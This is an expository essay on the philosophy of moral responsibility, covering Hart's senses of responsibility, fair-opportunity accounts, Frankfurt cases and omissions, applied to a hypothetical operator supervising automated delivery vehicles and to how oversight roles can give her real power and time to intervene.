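# The capacities needed for moral responsibility, and how supervisory roles over automated systems can preserve them

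## Responsibility, capacities and the supervisor of a machine

A person is morally responsible for an act, an omission or an outcome when she is a fair target of praise or blame for it. Most philosophers accept two requirements: she had enough control over what she did, and she knew, or should have known, enough about what she was doing. They disagree about what this control and knowledge consist of and how much of each is enough. These disputes matter for any job that involves supervising an automated system. An employer can give a supervisor a screen and a stop button without giving her the time or the information to prevent an accident. Whether she can fairly be blamed for an accident therefore depends on more than her job title.

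### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about accidents often shift from one to another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four of them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone on his ship. On his last voyage he was drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship and the deaths of those aboard. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors found him responsible for his actions. He always held the winter storms responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court held him legally responsible for the lives and property lost.

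*Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a post or a task. The captain would have had it even if nothing had gone wrong. *Causal responsibility* is having brought an outcome about. It implies no fault, so storms can have it as well as people. *Liability responsibility* is meeting the conditions under which others may punish a person, demand compensation from him or, in the moral case, blame him. *Capacity responsibility* is the ability to understand what law and morality require, to reason about it and to act on the conclusion. The doctors confirmed that the captain had this ability.

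A supervisor has role responsibility from her first day, because the post consists of duties. In "You were responsible for these vehicles, so you are responsible for the injury", "responsible" means duty in the first half and blame in the second, even though the inference sounds straightforward. To justify the blame, a critic has to show that she failed in a duty, that the failure made a difference to the injury, and that she had the capacities that blame presupposes. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two such capacities at the core of Hart's book and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. One is the cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action, and the other is the volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

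### The control condition and the epistemic condition

The first requirement, which philosophers call the *control condition*, is that a responsible person had enough control over what they did. A motorist whose brakes fail without warning does not meet it. The second, the *epistemic condition*, is that the person knew, or should have known, enough about what they were doing. A courier who delivers a parcel with no reason to suspect that it holds poison does not meet this condition. It includes the words "should have known" because ignorance is not always an excuse. For example, a motorist who drives on with the brake warning lamp lit cannot plead that she thought the brakes were sound.

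The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and freedom to choose. This list is compatible with the earlier one, because the causal connection and the freedom to choose are both matters of control. According to the entry, computer systems complicate all three conditions. They spread the causal contribution across designers, managers and users, and they hide from users most of the processing that their decisions depend on.

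Philosophers have long disagreed about how demanding the control condition should be. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, require only "guidance control", which means acting from one's own decision process when that process responds to reasons. Hart instead approached responsibility through excuses. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, he observed that advanced legal systems make liability to punishment for serious crimes depend on certain mental conditions, and that the easiest way to state these conditions is to list what excuses a person, such as being unconscious or being mistaken about the physical consequences of one's movements. Studying responsibility through what removes it has been a common method since.

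### Excuses, exemptions and fair opportunity

An *excuse* applies to a capable person who had no fair chance to avoid a particular wrong. An *exemption* applies to someone who lacks the relevant capacity altogether, such as a small child or a person with a severe mental illness. Both differ from a justification, which is a claim that the act was not wrong. The contrast between excuses and exemptions goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 work on resentment, gratitude and the other attitudes people take towards one another's conduct. Strawson separated cases in which such attitudes are out of place towards a person generally from cases in which they are out of place only towards one act.

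Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, think it a mistake to treat excuses and exemptions as separate classes, because the typical cases differ in three ways that can vary independently: how many kinds of action the obstacle affects, how long it lasts, and whether it is internal or external to the person. A phobia may last a lifetime but affect very little of what someone does, while dementia brought on by dehydration affects nearly everything but may pass within days. Brink and Nelkin therefore regard exemptions as excuses that are comparatively global or long-standing. Their account can accommodate a supervisor at the end of a double night shift, whose exhaustion is internal and affects most of what she does but will be gone after a day's sleep.

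Brink and Nelkin base their positive account on the idea that blame is fair only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. That opportunity consists of normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise wrongdoing and to conform one's conduct to that recognition. Situational control is the absence of outside factors that would deprive a competent person of a fair chance. The two differ as a *capacity*, a power that a person has in general, differs from an *opportunity*, the chance that a situation gives her to use it. Brink and Nelkin quote Hart, who held in 1961 that the people we punish should have had both normal capacities and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

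Responsibility depends on having the capacity, whether or not the person used it. If failing to use it were an excuse, nobody could blame weak-willed people or deliberate wrongdoers. On this account, a supervisor who sees a hazard, knows that she should stop the machine and lets it run because she wants to finish a text message has no excuse, since she had the competence and the chance to stop it.

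Brink and Nelkin's main example of lost situational control is duress, as when someone drives the getaway car in a robbery because the robbers have threatened his family. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, excuses him if a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist. Brink and Nelkin also mention a more ordinary obstacle, light too poor for someone to see that another person needs help. A frozen camera feed is the same kind of obstacle.

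Brink and Nelkin also consider whether capacity and opportunity are independent. One could fix a sufficient level of each and check them separately. Alternatively, the level of capacity a person needs could depend on the situation. Adolescents resist peer pressure less well than adults do, so the same pressure from a group may excuse a teenager but not her father. The second model fits supervision better. Ordinary concentration may be enough for watching one machine but far too little for watching twenty, in which case it makes little sense to certify the operator and the workload separately. Capacity and opportunity also come in degrees, so Brink and Nelkin accept partial responsibility, where a person deserves some blame, but not full blame.

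Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's version of the account cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to blame. A person can have the capacity to recognise a wrong and be under no pressure, yet still not know that what she is doing is wrong. Defenders can reply that she could have found out, but they then need to explain when a person should have found out. That is a good reason to treat the epistemic condition as a separate question and not to assume that capacity and opportunity already cover it.

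### Whether circumstances change the capacities themselves

Brink and Nelkin mostly write as if a person brings her capacities to a situation, which then either lets her use them or does not. Vargas (2013) rejects this view in *Building Better Beings*. He holds that the abilities that matter for responsibility are functions of agents and their contexts together, a position he calls circumstantialism.

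Holroyd, in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, explains Vargas's view with one of his own examples, stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a stereotype about one's group causes stress that impairs performance. Someone under that stress may fail to respond to reasons she would otherwise have noticed. Noticing that a colleague is upset, recognising a right and arguing about a duty also require different abilities, and a setting can impair one without affecting the others. A person may therefore be a responsible agent in one setting but not in another. Holroyd stresses that this is a stronger claim than saying the circumstances excuse her, because in those circumstances she is not a responsible agent at all. For Vargas, how much sensitivity to reasons is enough in a given setting depends on which standard would best help people in the actual world recognise moral considerations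 and respond to them.

Part of the motivation comes from situationism, a line of research in social psychology on how strongly small features of a setting affect conduct. Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, reviews an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson with students at a seminary. Each student was on the way to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, who was working with the experimenters. Of the students who believed they were early, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who believed they were on time and 10% of those who believed they were late. Vargas argues in his chapter *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013) that such findings threaten theories that base responsibility on responsiveness to reasons, at least until those theories give up some familiar assumptions. Brink, by contrast, sees little reason to deny that the people in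 these studies were responsible, and he accepts the situation as an excuse only in much harsher settings, such as the heat of battle.

Hurry changed what the students did, though one hurried student in ten did stop. We cannot choose between them from the numbers alone, because the students who walked past may have lost the ability to respond to a man in need, or may have kept it and failed to use it. Holroyd defends a rival to Vargas's view, which she develops from work by Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit. It holds that a person's capacity includes her power to become sensitive to new reasons through other people's expectations, much as an immune system can learn to respond to a new disease. A bad setting then does less to cancel responsibility, as long as there are people around who expect better.

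This matters in practice to anyone who designs a job. If an operator lacks a skill, the employer can train her or choose someone else. If she has the skill but the alarm sounds one second before impact, more training won't help, and the next operator will fail in the same way. An employer who mistakes the second problem for the first will discipline people for failures that the job caused. If Vargas is right, the job's design also affects whether the operator has the relevant capacity in the first place, because noise, workload and pace help determine it. Passing a test in a quiet classroom would then be weak evidence that she has that capacity in the control room at four in the morning.

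### Supervisory control and the loop

Engineers call this kind of work *supervisory control*. Thomas Sheridan's *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) uses the term for an arrangement in which one or more people give a computer instructions from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer senses and acts on the process. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Cruise control is a simple example, in which the driver sets a speed and watches the road while the car adjusts the throttle.

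The "loop" in "in the loop" and "on the loop" is this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. People use both phrases loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to define them by cause and effect. A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation that Sheridan helped to write. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so nothing happens if she stays silent. At level 6, the computer gives her a limited time to veto and then acts, so her silence lets the action go ahead.

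Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of supervisor "on the loop", according to when they act. A *synchronous* supervisor watches in real time and can intervene before a decision takes effect. An *asynchronous* supervisor reviews logs later and can change only future behaviour. An *anticipatory* supervisor sets limits in advance, such as the distance at which a vehicle must brake. Baum and Laux do not separately define a person *out of the loop*, but it follows that this is someone whose contribution the process does not need and who cannot change its decision. Their example of a car that brakes in an emergency comes close. The car brakes too fast for the driver to correct it, so a driver with no say over how the brakes behave is out of the loop for that decision, even though she is in the driving seat. If she can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, Baum and Laux count her as an anticipatory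 supervisor, and therefore on the loop. The same person's role can differ from one decision to another.

None of these positions guarantees real supervision. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop but supervises nothing. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone on the loop who is prepared for the work and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The system's design determines whether someone is on the loop, but their preparation and power to intervene have to be established separately. The same gap between a person's position in the system and their real power lies behind the idea of *meaningful human control*, which is control that lets others hold people responsible for what an automated system does.

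### The case of Ana

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose Ana supervises twelve automated delivery vehicles from a control room. The vehicles set their own routes and drive without needing her approval. Her screen shows each vehicle's position and camera feed, and she can order any of them to stop. One vehicle hits and injures a pedestrian at a crossing. Ana had not ordered it to stop.

Ana had role responsibility for the vehicle. She was, by her position, on the loop and synchronous, since the vehicle drove by default and she had a command for halting it. Whether she could have used that command in time is not part of the description, and if she could not, she was out of the loop for the decision that injured the man. Her causal part is harder to state, because she did nothing. Baum and Laux observe that when a supervisor watches and lets a machine proceed, her inaction makes no causal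 difference to that particular decision, yet her presence still matters if she would have prevented a bad one. Any blame for Ana must therefore rest on what she would and could have prevented. Several questions need an answer first:

1. What did her role require of her: watching all twelve feeds without a break, answering alarms, or helping a vehicle that asked for help?
2. Would a stop order have prevented the injury? The command had to reach the vehicle, and the vehicle had to brake, between the first sign of danger and the impact.
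3. Could Ana have given the order in that time, with eleven other vehicles to watch?
4. What did she know about the danger and about the limits of the vehicle, and what should she have known?
5. Was she able, at that moment, to notice the danger, see it as a reason to stop the vehicle and act on it? If her attention had lapsed, could she have kept it from lapsing?
6. Did anything outside her make stopping unreasonably hard, such as a manager who docked pay for needless stops?
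7. If she lacked control or knowledge at the crucial moment, had an earlier choice of hers taken it away, such as silencing an alarm that annoyed her?
8. Who else, among the designers, the managers and the people who set the staffing, contributed to the injury?

The answers can show that a supervisor deserves blame for something other than the injury. Suppose that the stop command had not worked all afternoon, Ana had no way of knowing this, and she spent the afternoon watching a film. No order from her would have saved the pedestrian, so it would be hard to blame her for his injury, but her employer and the public could still blame her for not watching. Most of the questions also allow an answer of "partly". If Ana was nine hours into her shift and had four seconds to act when a fresh operator would have needed three, she had some opportunity to prevent the injury, but a reduced one, and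 she deserves less blame as a result.

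## The ability to act otherwise

According to the *principle of alternate possibilities*, a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. This is the most familiar version of the control condition, and people rely on it whenever they answer an accusation with "I had no choice". It would seem to excuse a supervisor who had no working way to stop her machine. Since 1969, however, many philosophers have rejected the principle for acts. Whether something like it still holds for failures to act is a separate dispute, which matters more for supervisors because their usual fault is failing to act.

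### Why the principle attracts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) introduces the principle with an example in which Kurt steals John's lunch. Normally we would blame Kurt. But if a bully forced him to do it, or a neurological disorder compelled him, blame would no longer seem right, and the obvious explanation is that he had no alternative.

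People who act under compulsion usually lack other things besides alternatives, such as the ability to weigh reasons, and the loss of that ability might be what excuses them. Everyday cases rarely show which loss excuses them, because the two tend to occur together. The debate therefore relies on strange invented cases in which someone lacks alternatives but has everything else that responsibility could require.

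A more direct argument starts from the idea that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers often associate with Kant. Nobody has a duty to end world hunger single-handed, because nobody can. Suppose that Kristin robs a bank. The argument then runs:

1. If Kristin deserves blame for the robbery, she ought not to have committed it.
2. If she ought not to have committed it, she was able to refrain.
3. So if she deserves blame for the robbery, she was able to refrain.

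The argument from "ought implies can" supports the principle only for blame. Someone who does a good deed has done what she ought to do, so "ought implies can" requires only that she could do it, not that she could have done anything else. David Widerker makes a related point by asking what the person should have done instead. If a bug flies into Trent's mouth during a lecture and he coughs, he can ask the annoyed lecturer what he should have done instead, and she will have no answer.

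The word "could" can refer to a capacity alone or to a capacity together with the opportunity to use it. A man stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car, has the capacity to drive but not the opportunity. The principle in its traditional form requires both. Its defenders also say an earlier choice can meet this requirement. A man who turns violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from hitting someone, but he could have refrained from drinking.

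Much of the interest in the principle comes from the debate about *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If determinism is true and means that nobody can do otherwise, the principle implies that nobody is ever responsible for anything. *Incompatibilists* believe that determinism would rule out responsibility, and *compatibilists* deny this. A compatibilist who can show that the principle is false no longer has to explain how people could do otherwise in a deterministic world.

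### Frankfurt's counterexample

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, pointed out that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without bringing it about. Usually the same circumstances do both. A hypnotist's suggestion, for example, makes a man act and prevents him from acting otherwise. To separate the two, Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part, Frankfurt thought he would be fully responsible, even though the threat would have made him do the same thing anyway.

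A critic can reply that this Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but he prefers not to show his hand.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will step in, by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain, and make him decide on the act and perform it.
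3. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and performs it. Black does nothing.
4. Jones could not have done otherwise, since Black would have prevented it.
5. Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had no influence on what happened.

If the last two steps are both correct, the principle is false. Black need not be a person, and Frankfurt allowed a programmed machine or blind natural forces to take his place. Frankfurt's own, narrower principle excuses a person who acted as she did *only* because she could not have done otherwise.

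Fischer and Ravizza describe a driving-school car with dual controls. Sally steers right and the instructor lets her, but he would have taken over and turned right if she had tried to go anywhere else. She seems responsible for turning right, although the car would have gone right whatever she did. Software that could override her steering would put her in the same position.

### The dilemma defence

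Robert Kane and Widerker, among others, objected that Black needs a sign to predict Jones's choice. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. If the sign settles what Jones will decide, an earlier cause determines his decision, and an incompatibilist has no reason to accept that he is responsible for it. If it does not, Jones can show the sign and still decide the other way, so he has an alternative. Either way, the example no longer describes a person who is clearly responsible and also lacks alternatives.

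Fischer answers the deterministic half of the dilemma by pointing out that Black only watches. Since Black has no effect on Jones, he cannot be the reason Jones is not responsible, even if Jones turns out not to be. The lack of alternatives that Black creates therefore does not excuse Jones.

Derk Pereboom instead constructed a case in which no sign determines the choice. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He would decide against it only if a strong moral reason came to mind, and nothing determines whether one will. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Joe seems responsible, yet he could not have decided otherwise, because the thought he needed first would have set off the device. Alfred Mele and David Robb's version has no sign at all. Black starts a process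 in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Critics object that a brain that blocks every decision except one is hard to distinguish from a brain that determines that one.

Widerker himself later offered a case meant to overturn the principle. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, examines this case and two versions of Pereboom's tax example and finds that none of them succeeds.

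The dilemma's force depends on one's view of determinism. Compatibilists already believe that people can be responsible for determined choices, so they have no objection to a sign that determines Jones's choice. The dilemma therefore gives incompatibilists a reason to keep the principle but gives compatibilists little reason to return to it.

### The flicker of freedom

Other defenders of the principle argue that Black never removes every alternative. Jones could not avoid performing the act, but he could have avoided performing it *on his own*, in which case Black would have made him do it. Philosophers call this small remaining alternative a "flicker of freedom".

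Fischer replies that the alternative is too thin to explain anything. If Black steps in, Jones does nothing at all, so it is hard to see how that possibility could make Jones responsible for what he does when Black stays out. Some defenders answer that the alternative need not be an act, and that it may matter because it indicates that nothing determined Jones's choice. Others count Jones's failure to make the choice himself as something he does, at least in a broad sense. *Self-Inflicted Frankfurt-Style Cases and Flickers of Freedom* (Robinson, 2023) considers newer cases that aim to eliminate even the flicker and, after clarifying what it means to do something on one's own, concludes that they fail.

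Some compatibilists keep the principle too. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who begins with the commonsense view. In later work she holds, as do several other philosophers, that responsibility requires only the general ability to do otherwise, which Black leaves intact. But under this version of the principle, a dead stop button would not excuse an operator, because she still has the general ability to stop vehicles, just as the stranded man can still drive.

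### Guidance control

If Frankfurt is right, responsibility requires a kind of control that a person can have without having alternatives. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) describes a driver who turns right by steering in the normal way. He doesn't know that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right in the same way if he had tried to turn it in some other direction. He has *guidance control*, because he steers the car, but he lacks *regulative control*, the power to steer it somewhere else. Fischer and Ravizza believe that responsibility requires only guidance control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends the idea to what people do through autonomous machines.

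A person has guidance control of an act when it comes from a decision process that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call this process a "mechanism", and it is often ordinary deliberation. To test how responsive it is, they hold the kind of process and the laws of nature fixed, change the reasons, and consider what the person would do. They distinguish *receptivity*, the power to recognise reasons, from *reactivity*, the power to choose and act on those reasons.

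A person is *strongly* responsive to reasons if, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognise it and act on it. This is too demanding, because weak-willed people fail the test and we still blame them. *Weak* responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which she has a reason to do otherwise and acts on it. This is too lenient, because a man who would stop hitting strangers only if they wore green hats would pass. *Moderate* responsiveness lies between them. The person must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern, including some moral reasons, but needs to act on only one possible reason to do otherwise.

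Suppose Ana lets a vehicle run towards a stranger because she doesn't want to fill in an incident report, but would have stopped it for her own brother. Fischer and Ravizza would count that as enough reactivity for moral responsibility, even though it is a low standard. They argue that a process that can react to one reason can react to any, so a person who ignores the others is failing to use a power she has. Ana's receptivity, her ability to recognise reasons, has to be more regular. If she recognised a danger to one child as a reason to stop, but not the same danger to two children, we would doubt that she understood what was at stake.

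The process must also be her own. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza explain that it is her own if she has taken responsibility for it, which people normally learn to do while growing up. To do so, she must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for how she uses this power. Both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence.

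On this account, a woman with a severe fear of heights may see every reason to climb a ladder to a trapped child and still be unable to climb it. She is receptive to those reasons, but her fear keeps her on the ground regardless of them, so she lacks guidance control. An irresistible craving also excuses a drug user if it causes him to take the drug. In a later example of Frankfurt's, a man takes a drug for the pleasure he expects, unaware of an addiction that would have forced him to take it if he had decided against it. He is responsible because his act came from ordinary deliberation, which can respond to reasons.

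Fischer and Ravizza require ownership as well as responsiveness because of cases of manipulation. A scientist might secretly implant a process in someone's brain that responds well to reasons. The victim's conduct would pass the test for responsiveness, but the process would not be her own because she has never taken responsibility for acting from it.

Mele objected that a reaction to one possible reason is not enough. He described a man whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and who misses his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run outside if his house caught fire. So he seems to pass the test for reactivity, yet it would be harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. A defender of guidance control can reply that the fire would set off a different process, so his escape would not be evidence about the process that normally keeps him indoors.

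That reply depends on how we tell one process from another, and Fischer relies on clear cases, admitting that he has no explicit criterion. He also argues, about the processes that lead from a bodily movement to its effects, that vagueness in a theory is harmless if it occurs only where our judgements of responsibility are also unsure. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that guidance control is least informative about people under stress, as supervisors often are in an emergency, because it is often unclear where their deliberation ends and panic begins.

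### Failures to act

Omissions are harder for this account, because a person who does nothing makes no movement that she could guide. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1978 that even if Frankfurt had refuted the principle for acts, similar principles survive for omissions and outcomes. On these principles, a person is responsible for not doing something only if she could have done it, and for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. In his example, Bob sees a man being beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Bob doesn't know that every phone in the city is out of order. He does not seem responsible for not calling the police, though he may be responsible for not trying to call them.

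Philosophers have discussed a similar case, *Sharks*, at length. John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily reach the child, and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he got there. John may be responsible for his decision and for not trying. But most people judge that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, and the natural explanation is that he could not have saved the child.

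Two cases by Alison McIntyre cast doubt on that explanation. A forest ranger believes he could stop an approaching fire by burning the timber in its path with petrol from his truck, but he decides not to. In one version, the fuel tank has leaked and his matches are wet, and he does not seem responsible for failing to stop the fire. In the other, the petrol and matches are fine, but a neurologist is monitoring his thoughts and would have changed his mind if he had seriously considered acting. He never does, so the neurologist does nothing. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in this version either, yet he seems responsible. Frankfurt draws the same lesson from *Sharks*. He agrees that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, but denies that this is because a rescue was impossible.

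Fischer and Ravizza first concluded that responsibility requires alternatives for omissions but not for acts. They later abandoned this view and extended guidance control to omissions with a two-part test. The person's failure to move must come from her own, moderately responsive process, and the outcome must be sensitive to that failure, meaning that a different movement would have changed it. The second part holds actual conditions fixed and excludes *triggering events*, which did not occur but would have started a new chain of causes leading to the same outcome. Sharks already in the water and an empty fuel tank are actual conditions, so the child and the forest were lost whatever John and the ranger did. The neurologist never intervened, so that intervention is a triggering event and is excluded. In the neurologist version, the ranger's ordinary deliberation could have led him to start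 a backfire, and the backfire would have worked.

Randolph Clarke and McIntyre use a simpler test, under which a person can be responsible for an omission if she would have been able to perform the act had she intended and tried to, even if something would have prevented her from forming the intention. Carolina Sartorio instead appeals to causation. She argues that, unlike an act, an omission cannot cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. If so, John's failure to jump in did not cause the child's death.

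Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that none of these views succeeds. He connects *Sharks* to Frankfurt's example through three small changes. In the first case, the sharks are in a pen, and an observer would have released them if John had jumped in. In the second, there are no sharks, but the observer would have given John an irresistible urge to walk on if he had seriously considered a rescue. In the third, John rescues the child, and the observer would have given him an irresistible urge to do so if he had seriously considered walking on. The third case has the same structure as Jones and Black. If John is not responsible in *Sharks*, and none of the changes makes a difference, he is not responsible for the rescue either. By the same reasoning, Jones would not be responsible, and Frankfurt's counterexample would fail.

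To resist the conclusion, an opponent has to say which change makes the difference, and Swenson has an objection to each proposal:

- Fischer and Ravizza count the release of the penned sharks as a triggering event. They do not count the attack of the free sharks as one, because John's jump would have come first and led to it. But John's jump would also have come first, and led to the release, if the sharks were in a pen.
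- Clarke's test gives an odd result if Black plans to step in only after Jones forms the intention to vote for another candidate. Jones would be responsible for voting for candidate A but not for refraining from voting for candidate B, although he knew that in doing the one he was doing the other.
- Sartorio's view seems to clear John if the observer would have killed him with lightning for considering a rescue, since the child would have died anyway. Yet John seems just as responsible as when the observer would merely have changed his mind.

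An opponent could also reverse the argument and conclude that John *is* responsible in *Sharks*. Swenson accepts that this is possible but trusts his judgement about *Sharks* more, partly because the case is more realistic. His argument therefore does not prove the principle of alternate possibilities. It does show that anyone who keeps the usual verdicts about both Jones and John has to explain how the cases differ, and nobody has yet found a difference that everyone accepts.

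### Ana and the disconnected button

Suppose Ana sees one of her vehicles heading for a pedestrian while there is still time to stop it. She decides not to press the stop button because every stop requires an incident report. She doesn't know that a technician disconnected the button that morning. The button is a *pseudo-option*, an apparent choice that makes no difference to what happens. The vehicle hits and injures the pedestrian.

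Ana is responsible for *not trying* to stop the vehicle, and the theories agree on this. She could have pressed the button, and her decision came from ordinary deliberation that could have responded to the danger. She also should have pressed it, which answers Widerker's question. Her false belief that the button worked does not excuse her. If she had known that it didn't work, pressing it would have been pointless, and her duty would have been to warn someone.

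She is probably not responsible for *not stopping* the vehicle, although the theories give different reasons. For van Inwagen, it is enough that she could not have stopped it. For Clarke and McIntyre, it matters that she would have failed if she had tried, and for Fischer, that the vehicle would have kept going whatever she did with her hand. But someone who reverses Swenson's argument will blame her as they blame John, and someone who requires only a general ability to do otherwise cannot excuse her because of the button. Frankfurt's 1969 principle does not excuse her either, if we extend it to omissions, because it would apply only if she had let the vehicle run solely because the button was dead. However, his agreement about *Sharks* suggests that he would not hold her responsible for failing to stop the vehicle.

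The same answer applies to the injury if the button was her only means of preventing it. If she could have called the pedestrian over a loudspeaker, the dead button does not excuse her for the injury. If the button worked but the vehicle was slow to stop, Ana might be responsible for not stopping it, but not for an injury that would have happened before it halted. Van Inwagen's principle for facts, as *Reply to van Inwagen* states it, requires only that the person was "once able" to prevent the fact in question. If Ana skipped a test of the button at the start of her shift, she may have been able to prevent the injury then, and her responsibility for it depends on that earlier failure.

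The theories disagree more about obstacles that did not arise but would have if Ana had responded differently. Suppose the button works, but a colleague would have cut the signal if Ana had pressed it. Or suppose nobody would have interfered, but Ana would have frozen in panic if she had seriously considered pressing it, which she never did. The table shows whether each view allows us to hold her responsible for not stopping the vehicle, assuming she meets every other condition.

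| View | Button already disconnected | Colleague would have cut the signal | Panic would have frozen her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen: she must have been able to stop it | No | No | No |
| Clarke and McIntyre: she would have been able to, had she intended and tried | No | No | Yes |
| Fischer and Ravizza: she had guidance control of the omission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swenson's argument in reverse: obstacles that play no part never excuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

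The colleague corresponds to the observer with the penned sharks, so Fischer and Ravizza's "yes" is open to Swenson's objection. If Ana could not have brought herself to press the button, as in the panic case, then under van Inwagen's principle she is not responsible even for not trying, although she was only avoiding paperwork and never felt any fear. Fischer and Ravizza would still hold her responsible for not trying, because panic played no part in her decision.

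## The power and time to intervene

Ana could not stop the vehicle because her button was disconnected, but a working button alone would not have been enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls what she lacked *causal power*, the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world. For a supervisor, this aspect is usually the harm she is there to prevent. How much power she needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using software to assess university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier.

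In practice, a supervisor needs a means of intervening that works, an action that would avert the harm, enough time to choose that action and carry it out, and authority to take it without penalty. Any one of these can be missing while she has the others. Suppose that one of Ana's vehicles has stopped on a railway crossing and a train is coming:

- Ana has a command that would move the vehicle off the track, and she sends it in good time, but the radio link is down.
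- The link works and the train is a minute away, but the only command on her screen is "stop", and the vehicle has already stopped.
- She has the right command and a working link, but the first warning reaches her one second before the train does.
- She has the command, the link and a full minute, but the company reserves driving commands for an engineer who has gone home, and it dismisses operators who break the rule.

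Authority differs from the other three. In the other cases nothing Ana did could have saved the vehicle, but in the last case she could still have sent the command, and it would have worked. The company's rule changes what others can fairly expect of her without reducing her power over the vehicle. If a child were in the vehicle's path, many people would expect her to break the rule.

### Pseudo-options and unattractive options

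A button that does nothing is an obvious pseudo-option, but Sterz and colleagues also include cases where nobody in the workplace takes the person's actions into account. For example, a clerk who can object to a decision only on a form that nobody reads has a pseudo-option, even though the form itself works. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line for fun.

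An option is real if taking it would have changed the outcome, however burdensome it is for the person who takes it. The incident report that put Ana off pressing the button was such a burden. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must file a report after overriding a machine may hold back if they think they could not justify the override. A reporting requirement is therefore a plausible way for an employer to discourage intervention without disabling anything.

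A minor personal consequence is a poor excuse for letting someone get hurt, but a severe one, such as losing one's job, may be a partial excuse, for the same reason that Brink and Nelkin accept duress as an excuse. In both cases the option to intervene is real, so the remedy is to change the rules, whereas a pseudo-option needs to be repaired or redesigned.

An option can be real but unreliable, such as a stop command that gets through seven times in ten. If Ana doesn't send it, she gives up a good chance of saving the pedestrian, and others can blame her for that, even though nobody can say whether this command would have arrived.

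### How long a person needs

Most measurements of the time people need to intervene come from research on cars. In *conditionally automated* driving, the car drives itself and the driver can do something else, such as watch a video, but she must take over when the car reaches a situation it cannot handle. The *time budget* is the time the car gives her to do so. Her *takeover time* runs from the car's request to her first conscious use of the steering wheel or the brake.

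*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Some of this variation comes from the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers also differ, and some take much longer than average, so a car that gives everyone the average time gives many drivers too little. The range is even wider when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier study in which non-critical takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

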